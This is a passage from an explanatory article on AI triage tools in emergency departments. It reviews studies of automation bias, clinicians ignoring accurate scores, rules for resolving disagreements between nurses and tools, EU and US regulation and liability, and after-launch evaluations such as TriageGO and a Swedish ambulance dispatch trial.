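| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong. The table compares correct suggestions with incorrect ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers.

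*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, did include an unaided baseline. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked through two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

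Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Predictions from the standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and those from the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The loss was about four times the gain, so at those rates the AI would improve accuracy overall only if biased predictions made up less than about a fifth of the total.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors received these unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the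 six cases.

The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, scores in those cases fell by about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

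*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports on 59 nurses, the participants who most resemble triage staff, and nine doctors, all recruited through an online panel. Each person accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. They learned after every case whether the AI had been right, yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

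The participants told Choudhury and colleagues that they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't rely on a survey of nurses' trust to learn how they act on recommendations. In this pilot study, nobody verified the participants' credentials, and no group worked without AI. The study also can't show the effect of time pressure, because the set of cases with a 45-second limit contained different cases from the other set.

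### Doctors who improved on poor advice

A newer experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care doctors how much fluid and blood-pressure medicine to give to patients with sepsis. The researchers chose six difficult cases in which their AI system often gave poor advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Each doctor saw the advice in one of three formats and had one case with no advice.

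| What the doctors saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation. They chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen it, and good advice didn't shift their choices significantly more than poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, and that nearby treatment was often optimal. A few participants said the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

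None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close, so the result doesn't show that the AI helped. It does show that expert doctors can start from a poor suggestion and reach a better decision.

Triage leaves less room for small adjustments to the advice. A doctor treating sepsis can change a fluid dose slightly and arrive at the right one. A nurse can move the man with back pain from the suggested level 4 to level 3, but he remains in the wrong queue. If the tool classifies patients only as low or high risk, the nurse has no intermediate level to choose.

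None of these experiments took place at a triage desk, where automation bias would probably be stronger. The advice in the experiments was wrong in 30% to 52% of the main cases, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. With cut-off A from the earlier example, only six of 3,000 low-risk labels were wrong, or one in 500. A nurse who sees 20 such labels a shift would meet a wrong one about once every 25 shifts, and in between she would come to see checking them as a waste of time.

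### Whether explanations help

Developers often offer explanations as the remedy, on the theory that a clinician who sees why a tool reached its answer can tell when the reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by also showing half their participants a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the heatmap and 2.9 without it, while the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with the heatmap and 11.3 without it. The estimated difference between those losses was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made no difference to the harm.

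Some of these heatmaps made the fault visible. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour explained that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model, which is hard to do while making a diagnosis.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Explanations in words may work better than coloured maps. In another experiment, radiologists diagnosed more accurately when a language model set out its reasoning step by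 step than when it gave only its answer. Written explanations are therefore worth testing in triage, although a triage nurse has less time to read them than a radiologist in a study.

A triage tool's explanation also can't include information the tool never received. For the man with back pain, it might list his age, normal pulse and normal blood pressure as reasons for level 4. All of these are true, and none would make the nurse suspicious. The tool made the error because it had no record of his pallor and restlessness. A short line stating what was missing, such as "no information on onset of pain or appearance", would probably help her more than a breakdown of the information the tool had.

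Better evidence supports a warning about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

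The traffic light serves as a second opinion. It signals when the doctor should check the advice more carefully, but it doesn't explain the advice. The trial tested all the cues together and had no group of doctors working without AI, so it can't show which cues worked or whether the doctors would have done better unaided. The three language models may also make the same mistake, in which case the light is green when it should be red. For triage, an experienced nurse is a more independent second opinion, if the hospital can spare one.

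### When doctors ignore an accurate tool

The opposite failure is just as well documented. The MARS-ED trial, at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that uses a patient's age, sex and routine blood tests to predict death within 31 days. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,303 adult emergency patients to standard care with or without the score. All were treated by internal medicine specialists and had at least four blood test results.

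The score predicted death well, with an AUC of 0.84. Before seeing it, the doctors answered questions about how worried they were, how severe the illness was and whether the patient's death would surprise them. Their answers had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76. Yet the score led doctors to change the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients. Allowing for chance, the true rate of such changes is almost certainly below 1%. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

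The score was higher than the doctors expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, but they almost never acted on the difference.

Timing is a likely reason, because the doctors saw the score only after they had finished their assessment and made a preliminary plan. By then, they had an explanation for the patient's condition and could easily set aside a score that didn't fit it. But the trial's design makes it impossible to separate timing from other causes. Doctors also can't tell from a high risk of death within a month what to do differently, particularly for a frail 85-year-old who is already going to a ward. Some of the plans may also have been right. ReachMD notes that the trial was too small to detect most effects on patients, so it can't show whether ignoring the score did any harm.

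Staff may also ignore a tool if they cannot act on its output. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes an admission predictor in Leiden, the Netherlands, that stayed accurate after its introduction but that staff seldom used. The main problem was whether the department and the wards could act on its predictions. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1%, but nobody can attribute the rise to the tool, because staff used it so little and the mix of patients was different.

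The same clinician may rely too heavily on the tool and later dismiss it. For example, a nurse who has accepted every label for 25 shifts might start rejecting them all after the first serious miss. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that ten of 57 studies described excessive reliance on AI, while others described clinicians dismissing alerts. In some studies, trust collapsed after people saw the system make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range.

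MARS-ED and the wrong-advice experiments suggest that the tool's label may pull a nurse's judgement towards it if she sees it first, but that she may ignore it if she sees it last. The hospital's rule for settling disagreements has to address both risks.

### Four rules for the same 200 patients

Suppose a department sees 10,000 patients, 200 of them high-risk. The nurse and the tool rate every patient separately, as in a silent test. Both identify 140 of the 200, only the nurse identifies 20, only the tool identifies 26, and neither identifies 14. Among the other 9,800 patients, the nurse and the tool each wrongly rate 2,000 as high-risk, with 1,200 patients appearing in both groups.

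| Rule | High-risk patients found | Missed | Patients overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone decides | 160 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Tool alone decides | 166 | 34 | 2,000 |
| Either may raise priority | 186 | 14 | 2,800 |
| Either may lower priority | 140 | 60 | 1,200 |

The tool is slightly more sensitive than the nurse, but letting it decide alone would find only six more patients. Letting either raise the priority finds 26 more, because the two tend to miss different people. Under that rule, a patient goes to the slower queue only if the nurse and the tool both assign them to it. If either may lower the priority, one mistake is enough to send a sick patient there, and the department misses more patients than it would without a tool.

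Most hospitals use none of these rules exactly. The nurse sees the tool's suggestion and then decides, so the result depends on which suggestions change her mind. If she accepts a share *a* of the tool's correct warnings and gives in to a share *b* of its wrong low-risk labels, then

high-risk patients found = 160 + 26*a* − 20*b*

| How the nurse responds | *a* | *b* | Patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
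| Ignores the tool | 0% | 0% | 160 |
| Follows half of its advice, good or bad | 50% | 50% | 163 |
| Accepts most warnings and resists most wrong labels | 80% | 20% | 177 |
| Resists most warnings and accepts half of the wrong labels | 20% | 50% | 155 |

In the last row, a nurse finds fewer high-risk patients with the tool than she would alone, even though the tool is better than she is and she is free to override it. This is why a hospital should worry less about how often nurses agree with the tool than about whether they raise or lower a patient's urgency when they disagree.

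Automation bias can weaken the safer rule, "either may raise", too. If the nurse sees the tool's low-risk label first and accepts it for half of the 20 patients whom only she would have found, the number found falls from 186 to 176. The rule needs two separate judgements, so she should enter her own level before she sees the tool's. That takes a few seconds, since she has to choose a level anyway.

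### The cost of letting either raise the priority

Finding the 26 extra high-risk patients also puts 800 patients who could have waited into the faster queue, or about 31 for each one found. By the standards of the earlier section on cut-offs, that is worthwhile for anyone who considers a missed case more than 31 times as bad as overtriage. But the faster queue grows from 2,160 patients to 2,986, a 38% increase. In a crowded department, the 160 high-risk patients the nurse would have found by herself now wait behind more people.

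The comparison is also biased towards the rule. If the hospital lowered the tool's cut-off until it flagged 2,986 patients, the tool alone might also find about 186. The options should therefore be compared using queues of equal size, as in the silent test.

A second assessment can keep most of the tool's benefit with less overtriage. The tool moves 826 patients into the faster queue whom the nurse would have left in the slower one. Of these, 26 are high-risk and 800 are not. Suppose a senior nurse spends three minutes with each patient, repeating the vital signs and asking about the onset of symptoms. She keeps 23 of the 26 in the faster queue and returns 600 of the 800 to the slower one. The department then finds 183 high-risk patients and overtriages 2,200, or about nine extra overtriaged patients for each extra high-risk patient found.

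The reviews would take about 41 hours per 10,000 visits. A department with 50,000 visits a year would review 11 patients a day, taking a little over half an hour in total. The patient should keep the higher priority until the review happens. Otherwise, the nurse alone would decide on the busiest days, when nobody is free to do the review.

These benefits depend on the reviewer judging independently. If she knows that a colleague has seen the patient and thinks the tool is wrong, she may just confirm that opinion. If she keeps only ten of the 26, the department finds 170. One remedy is to send her some patients whom only the first nurse raised, without telling her who raised each one. Reviewing all of those would double the work, so the department may have to review only a sample.

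The hospital can limit overtriage in other ways. It can set a higher cut-off for warnings than for low-risk labels, leaving a band in the middle where the tool makes no suggestion. It can also respond to some warnings with a quick test instead of a higher triage level, as Kaiser Permanente does with electrocardiograms for possible heart attacks. Rules for settling disagreements don't help the 14 patients whom both the nurse and the tool overlooked, and only someone who checks on people in the waiting room will find them.

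An exception may be reasonable for patients whom the tool would move to a less urgent level. A department that buys a tool to fill its fast track will lose much of the benefit if any nurse's doubt is enough to keep a patient in the ordinary queue. It could let a second clinician approve the lower level after seeing the patient. The tool's label alone should never be enough to move a patient down, because the tool may have learned an error like the one that made asthma look safe in the pneumonia data.

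### Making overrides easy and useful

Nurses' changes can improve a standard triage result. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* compared injured children's levels on a standard triage scale before and after nurses modified them. The modified levels better predicted hospital admission, emergency surgery, cost and length of stay. The staff caring for the children see the modified level, which may affect some of these outcomes, so the finding doesn't prove that the nurses were right, but it gives hospitals no reason to treat a nurse's change as a mistake.

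Raising a patient's urgency level should take one click and need no written reason. If the hospital wants reasons, it can offer a few to choose from, including "looks unwell", and collect longer ones later for a sample of patients. Lowering the level against the tool's warning is riskier and can reasonably require more effort, such as a second look.

Managers should track what happens to patients after a disagreement, not how often nurses and the tool agree. They can count how many patients turned out to be high-risk, using the same definition as in the silent test, and do so separately for cases where the nurse raised the tool's risk label and cases where the nurse lowered it. If nurses overruled 500 low-risk labels and ten of those patients were high-risk, the overrides found ten people whom the tool would have sent to the slower queue. A reviewer who looked only at the other 98% might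 call the overrides a waste.

Psychological safety, meaning feeling able to speak up without being punished, also seems to affect whether nurses want to use such a tool. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai who had all used the same AI triage system for at least three months, and found that psychological safety was associated with their intention to use it. Intention is not a measure of accuracy, and a survey at one point in time can't show which caused the other. Still, a nurse who expects to be blamed for wrongly overriding the tool has an obvious reason to accept its label.

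### What the law asks

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

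These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Those products include medical devices, so a hospital should ask which date its vendor is working towards.

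The experiments suggest that a hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 without protecting many patients. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models and were free to reject the advice, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. A department that wants oversight to work has to give nurses time to disagree and check whether they do.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. Triage normally falls outside that rule if a nurse signs off on it. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Whether that reasoning extends to triage is unsettled. A hospital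 whose nurses accept nearly every label the tool assigns would find it harder to argue that a person made the decision.

US federal law approaches the question through the definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how it applies these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption and warned that urgency makes automation bias more likely. In the revision, it was more lenient toward some software that gives a single recommendation.

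A triage tool fits the exemption from FDA clearance poorly. A nurse with a few minutes per patient can read a list of reasons, but she can hardly review how a model weighed them, especially if the vendor keeps its cut-offs secret. The hospital should ask whether the FDA has cleared the tool and, if not, why the vendor believes it is exempt. Neither clearance nor an exemption would show that the tool is accurate for the hospital's own patients.

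### Who answers for an error

In the United States, malpractice law generally asks whether a clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A nurse therefore has no complete defence merely because she followed the tool or used her own judgement. The hospital may be liable for its staff's mistakes and for its own, such as installing a tool without testing it. The vendor may be liable for a defective product, although it may try to shift the cost to the hospital by contract. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from December 2026.

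Few courts have dealt with a clinician who departed from AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient. They varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor had followed it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for an unusual dose did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

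*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, is closer to triage because it concerns a missed diagnosis. Participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. Telling them how often the AI made errors could soften that judgement. In both studies, people read a short account without hearing expert witnesses or talking to other jurors, so the results are only a rough guide to real verdicts.

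If real juries reasoned the same way, a nurse would take a larger legal risk by dismissing a correct warning than by accepting a wrong low-risk label. That would push nurses to act on warnings, which helps the patients whom only the tool identifies but also increases overtriage. They would have little reason to override a wrong low-risk label, as the nurse needs to do for the man with back pain.

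A written rule can correct some of that imbalance. If the hospital's policy states that a nurse may always raise a patient's level, and that a low-risk label never replaces her own assessment, the nurse who gives the man level 2 is following the policy. The record should show her initial level, the tool's suggestion, the tool's version, any information it lacked and the final decision. Without her initial level, a reviewer of a missed case could not tell whether she had overlooked the danger or had seen it and then deferred to the label.

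## Measuring whether care gets faster and who is missed after launch

After launch, a hospital needs to measure whether patients reach a doctor sooner and what happens to those the tool classified as able to wait. A department can shorten its average wait by seeing quick cases first, even as its sickest patients wait longer.

### What a new order can and can't do

Suppose one doctor starts at 9:00 with four people waiting. In order of arrival, they are a woman with long-standing abdominal pain who needs 40 minutes, a man with a sprained ankle who needs 10, a student with a sore throat who needs 10, and a man with a dangerous infection who needs 30. The table shows how many minutes each person waits.

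| Order | Abdominal pain | Ankle | Throat | Infection | Average wait | Doctor finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 37.5 | 10:30 |
| Quickest first | 50 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10:30 |
| Most urgent first | 30 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 45 | 10:30 |
| Infection, then quickest | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10:30 |

Seeing the quickest cases first gives the lowest average, but the man with the infection waits 20 minutes for antibiotics. Seeing patients in strict order of urgency gets him treated at once but gives the worst average of the four. No order lets the doctor finish before 10:30, because the work takes 90 minutes. If similar patients keep arriving every 20 minutes, the queue will grow under any rule, since each needs 22.5 minutes on average.

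A fast track can save more time than changing the order in which patients are seen. If a nurse practitioner already on shift treats the ankle and the throat in a side room, the doctor has only 70 minutes of work left and finishes at 10:10. This helps if the nurse practitioner had time to spare, or if the side room saves two people from waiting for a bed they didn't need. If she was busy in the main area, patients there lose the time the fast track gains. The tool chooses who goes to the fast track, and its worst mistake would be to send the man with the infection there.

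The hospital can also request a ward bed earlier. Suppose the man with the infection needs one and the ward takes two hours to prepare it. If the doctor requests it at 9:30, he leaves the emergency department at 11:30. If a model's prediction prompts the request at 9:05, he leaves at 11:05, and another patient gets his place 25 minutes sooner. But if the ward has no free bed until evening, the earlier request doesn't help him leave any sooner. The admission predictor in Leiden, which staff seldom used, had this problem.

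### TriageGO in three emergency departments

The fullest evidence on a triage tool in daily use is for TriageGO, which suggests a triage level based on a patient's predicted risks of critical care, emergency surgery and admission. Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system started using it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025) compared 83,404 visits in the 180 days before each launch with 91,244 in the 180 days after it. Levin and colleagues added further figures in their economic study.

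| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time from arrival to a care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Visits at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Visits at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients given level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |

The last row is the most important. Nurses gave the top two levels to a smaller share of patients overall, but to a larger share of those who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. So they didn't find more critically ill patients just by calling more people urgent. They became no better, however, at identifying patients who would need emergency surgery.

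The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for only the differences they had measured between the two periods. At the first department to launch, the "before" period included the winter of 2020–21, when the COVID-19 pandemic was filling intensive care units and keeping many other patients away. The six months before each launch also fell in different seasons from the six months after it. Staggering the launches reduces these problems because no single event could coincide with all three, but hospitals were recovering from the pandemic for much of the study.

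Some of the results suggest that other changes contributed. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press report on the study, high-acuity patients waited over two hours less to go to critical care. Getting to a care area four minutes sooner seems unlikely to save two hours by itself, but lower demand for intensive care beds could.

Visits also rose by 9.6%, which is more than the shorter stay can explain. Levin and colleagues attribute the increase to the capacity that the shorter stay created. But if patients' combined time in a department stays constant, cutting the typical stay from 311 to 292 minutes makes room for only 311/292, or about 6.5% more patients. This calculation is rough because it uses medians, but it leaves about a third of the growth unexplained. By the same measure, the departments were about 3% fuller after the launch than before it.

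The tool may also have affected the outcome used to judge it, which can't happen in a silent test. If doctors are more willing to send a patient to intensive care when the patient is assigned level 2 rather than level 3, the 83.1% could rise even if no nurse made a better decision.

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse than the tool on every measure. The researchers point out that the first group may simply have been better nurses, who could tell when the tool was right. If so, getting other nurses to agree more might not improve their decisions. A hospital could check this by comparing each nurse's accuracy before and after the launch. If the high-agreement nurses were already more accurate before the launch, their agreement with the tool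 doesn't explain their lead.

Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the tool. Danaher, whose subsidiaries sell it, paid for the economic study. Levin and Hinson work for Danaher and are entitled to royalties, and Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but nobody without them has repeated the study yet. A randomized trial would provide much stronger evidence than another before-and-after comparison.

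The economic results depend heavily on how a department's costs change with the number of patients. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was profit if most costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. A tool that shortened stays by 5% could therefore cost up to $66.02 a visit under the first assumption, but only $4.69 under the second, before the hospital lost money. In a department with no unmet demand, the limit is $8.00, and only if the hospital cuts overtime and agency staff. The $66.02 limit depends entirely on treating more people, which uses up much of the time the tool saves.

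### When a steady rate hides more missed patients

Visits at level 4 or 5 rose 62%, from 19,934 to 32,300. Fewer than 4% of these patients were admitted, both before and after the launch. That seems reassuring, because it suggests the tool didn't fill the fast track with sicker people.

But more patients started at level 4 or 5 in the second period, so even a steady admission rate means more of them were admitted. If the rate was 3.5% in both periods, the number admitted rose from 698 to 1,131. Growth in visits alone would have raised it to about 763, so most of the increase came from the shift towards levels 4 and 5.

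Most of these patients needed a bed rather than a doctor within minutes, so they weren't all triage errors. But the same arithmetic applies to the dangerous cases. Suppose that, both before and after, 3% of all visits were by critically ill patients and two in every 1,000 patients at level 4 or 5 were critically ill. The number of critically ill patients in the slow or fast-track queue would then have risen from 40 to 65. The table shows how this could happen even as nurses became better at spotting critical illness. The top row comes from the study, and the other two are calculated from the invented rates.

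| Level given to every 1,000 critically ill patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 788 | 831 |
| 3 | 196 | 145 |
| 4 or 5 | 16 | 24 |

In this example, the nurses undertriage fewer critically ill patients overall, but 50% more end up on the fast track with sprains and sore throats, where staff expect minor problems. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to those 24. They may do better than they would have at level 3 if a clinician examines them within half an hour, but much worse if fast-track staff order few tests and send patients home quickly.

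A hospital should therefore report missed patients per 10,000 visits as well as per 10,000 low-risk labels. In the example, the rate per 10,000 visits rises from 4.8 to 7.1 while the rate per 10,000 low-risk labels stays at 20. The hospital should also check which complaints are now triaged differently. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients after the launch. That may be right for young people with normal readings, but a hospital that saw the same change should check those records first for missed heart attacks.

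### Treating patients in chairs

A patient who can sit up doesn't need a bed. In *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, Feizi and colleagues (2026) built a protocol for deciding which patients to treat in a seated area and when. They trained their model on nearly 50,000 visits to Mayo Clinic Arizona, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding*.

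The model predicts whether an arriving patient will need a bed. The researchers then put its scores into a mathematical model of the queue, worked out which rule would give the shortest stays, and simplified that rule into a protocol staff could follow. Wrong predictions cause delays, because staff have to move a seated patient who turns out to need a bed, and a patient who could have sat takes a bed that someone else then has to wait for.

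In a before-and-after test, the protocol cut the average stay by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, without extra staff or space. The reduction remained after the researchers adjusted for other possible causes, and they found no adverse effect on quality of care. It is close to the 5% reduction reported for TriageGO, and both results are weakened by the lack of random assignment. Patients who don't need a bed may still be in danger. Someone with an early heart attack can sit in a chair, so the hospital still has to decide separately how soon a doctor sees them.

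HealthDay (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that a department with 40,000 visits a year could recover about 6,800 bed-hours and treat nearly 2,000 more patients. If the 11 minutes saved are 4.2% of a typical stay, that stay lasts about 4.4 hours. At that length, 6,800 hours would be enough for roughly 1,550 patients, so treating nearly 2,000 would require the extra patients to have shorter stays than average. The department would also need to be able to use the saved time, which is much less useful at four in the morning, when beds are empty anyway, than at six in the evening.

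### A randomized trial with ambulances

The strongest study design here comes from outside the emergency department. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a risk score helps ambulance dispatchers choose between patients when too few ambulances are free. The MADLAD trial ran at two dispatch centres in central Sweden from February 2021 to December 2024. Much like triage nurses, the dispatchers had to decide who should get help first among several patients who all seemed able to wait.

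When an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority adults needed it, the dispatcher selected those patients on the screen and pressed a button. The computer then randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or stored the scores without showing them. In both cases, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing who got the ambulance. The score was based on call notes and answers to standard questions. It combined the predicted chances of an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days.

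The researchers judged each choice using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which grades how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. They used the crew's first readings and counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, including ties. The crews didn't know whether the dispatcher had seen a recommendation. The model hadn't been trained to predict NEWS, so the comparison didn't favour the model's own definition of risk.

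| | Situations | First ambulance went to the sickest patient |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 585 | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 660 | 68.3% |

The tool led to one more correct choice in about every 17 situations. That is a small gain, but it nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance. It is also uncertain, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues filled in some missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they report that a different set of random numbers could change whether the result was statistically significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 so that the trial could go into a doctoral thesis.

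Dispatchers may also have tried to get round the randomization. The group with the tool was noticeably larger, and more of the abandoned attempts had started in the group without it, which suggests that some dispatchers tried again when no recommendation appeared. If they did this mainly when the choice was difficult, the group without the tool was left with easier cases, and the trial underestimates the tool's benefit.

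A monitoring committee found no safety problems, but with no incidents reported in 660 situations, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 220. The trial included only people whom a nurse had already judged to be low-priority, and it was too small to detect a difference in deaths. It provides some evidence that such a tool can improve the choice between waiting patients, but little evidence about whether the tool saves lives.

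Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest predicted risk 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 54.0% when they couldn't, but the doctors in the MARS-ED trial changed one treatment plan in 644. The Swedish tool may have had more influence because dispatchers saw its recommendation while they were deciding, and it answered the question they faced. If they had always followed it, an estimated 72.2% of their choices would have been correct. They paid little attention to a coloured marker of the model's confidence. They followed 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, although the high-confidence ones were correct considerably more often.

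### The Istanbul mortality result

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger benefit than any of these. It compared Infermedica, a commercial AI system, with the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System at a busy state hospital in Istanbul. Nurses used each system for 6,000 adults over 23 days in October and November 2024. The odds of death in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI system than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). An effect that large would make triage software one of the most effective treatments in emergency medicine.

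The confidence interval alone makes this hard to believe. With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow requires roughly 150 deaths in the AI group and 370 in the Manchester group. More than 6% of the Manchester patients would have died before leaving the emergency department. Yet the study excluded anyone who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, the people most likely to die there.

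The groups also weren't alike. Boğa classified every patient's risk as good, moderate or poor from vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, and says the same standard applied to all three groups. If so, random allocation should have produced similar proportions. But 20.0% of the Manchester patients were in the poor category, compared with 9.9% of the AI patients, a difference much too large for chance. Either the Manchester group was sicker from the start, or the classification depended on the triage system. The analysis adjusted for vital signs and other illnesses, but we can't rely on it while it's unclear what the groups were.

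Other figures in the paper don't fit together:

- The age table is supposed to describe 18,000 patients but adds up to 17,746. People over 85 may be missing from it.
- Two doctors reviewed 300 records from each group for triage errors, but the table of errors gives results for 6,000. The AI group's error rate of 0.93% would be 2.8 patients out of 300.
- The satisfaction table also lists 6,000 patients in each group, although only 12,800 of the 18,000 answered the survey. Every score in the AI group was between 8 and 10, and every score in the Manchester group was between 6 and 8.

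The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. It waived consent on the grounds that staff had provided only standard care, although the hospital's standard was a three-colour scale and the study had nurses use three other systems. Boğa describes the allocation as random in some places and the study as observational in others, and warns several times against concluding that the AI system caused the differences.

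The AI system may also have shortened some patients' waits by delaying others. Patients waited 15 minutes on average with the AI system, 25 with the Emergency Severity Index and 35 with Manchester. If all three groups were waiting for the same doctors, moving a patient forward in one group delayed someone in another, so a hospital that used the AI system for everyone couldn't expect an average wait of 15 minutes. Hospitals should not consider the mortality result or the waiting times when deciding whether to buy a tool until independent researchers have checked the original records.

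### Hospitals with fewer resources

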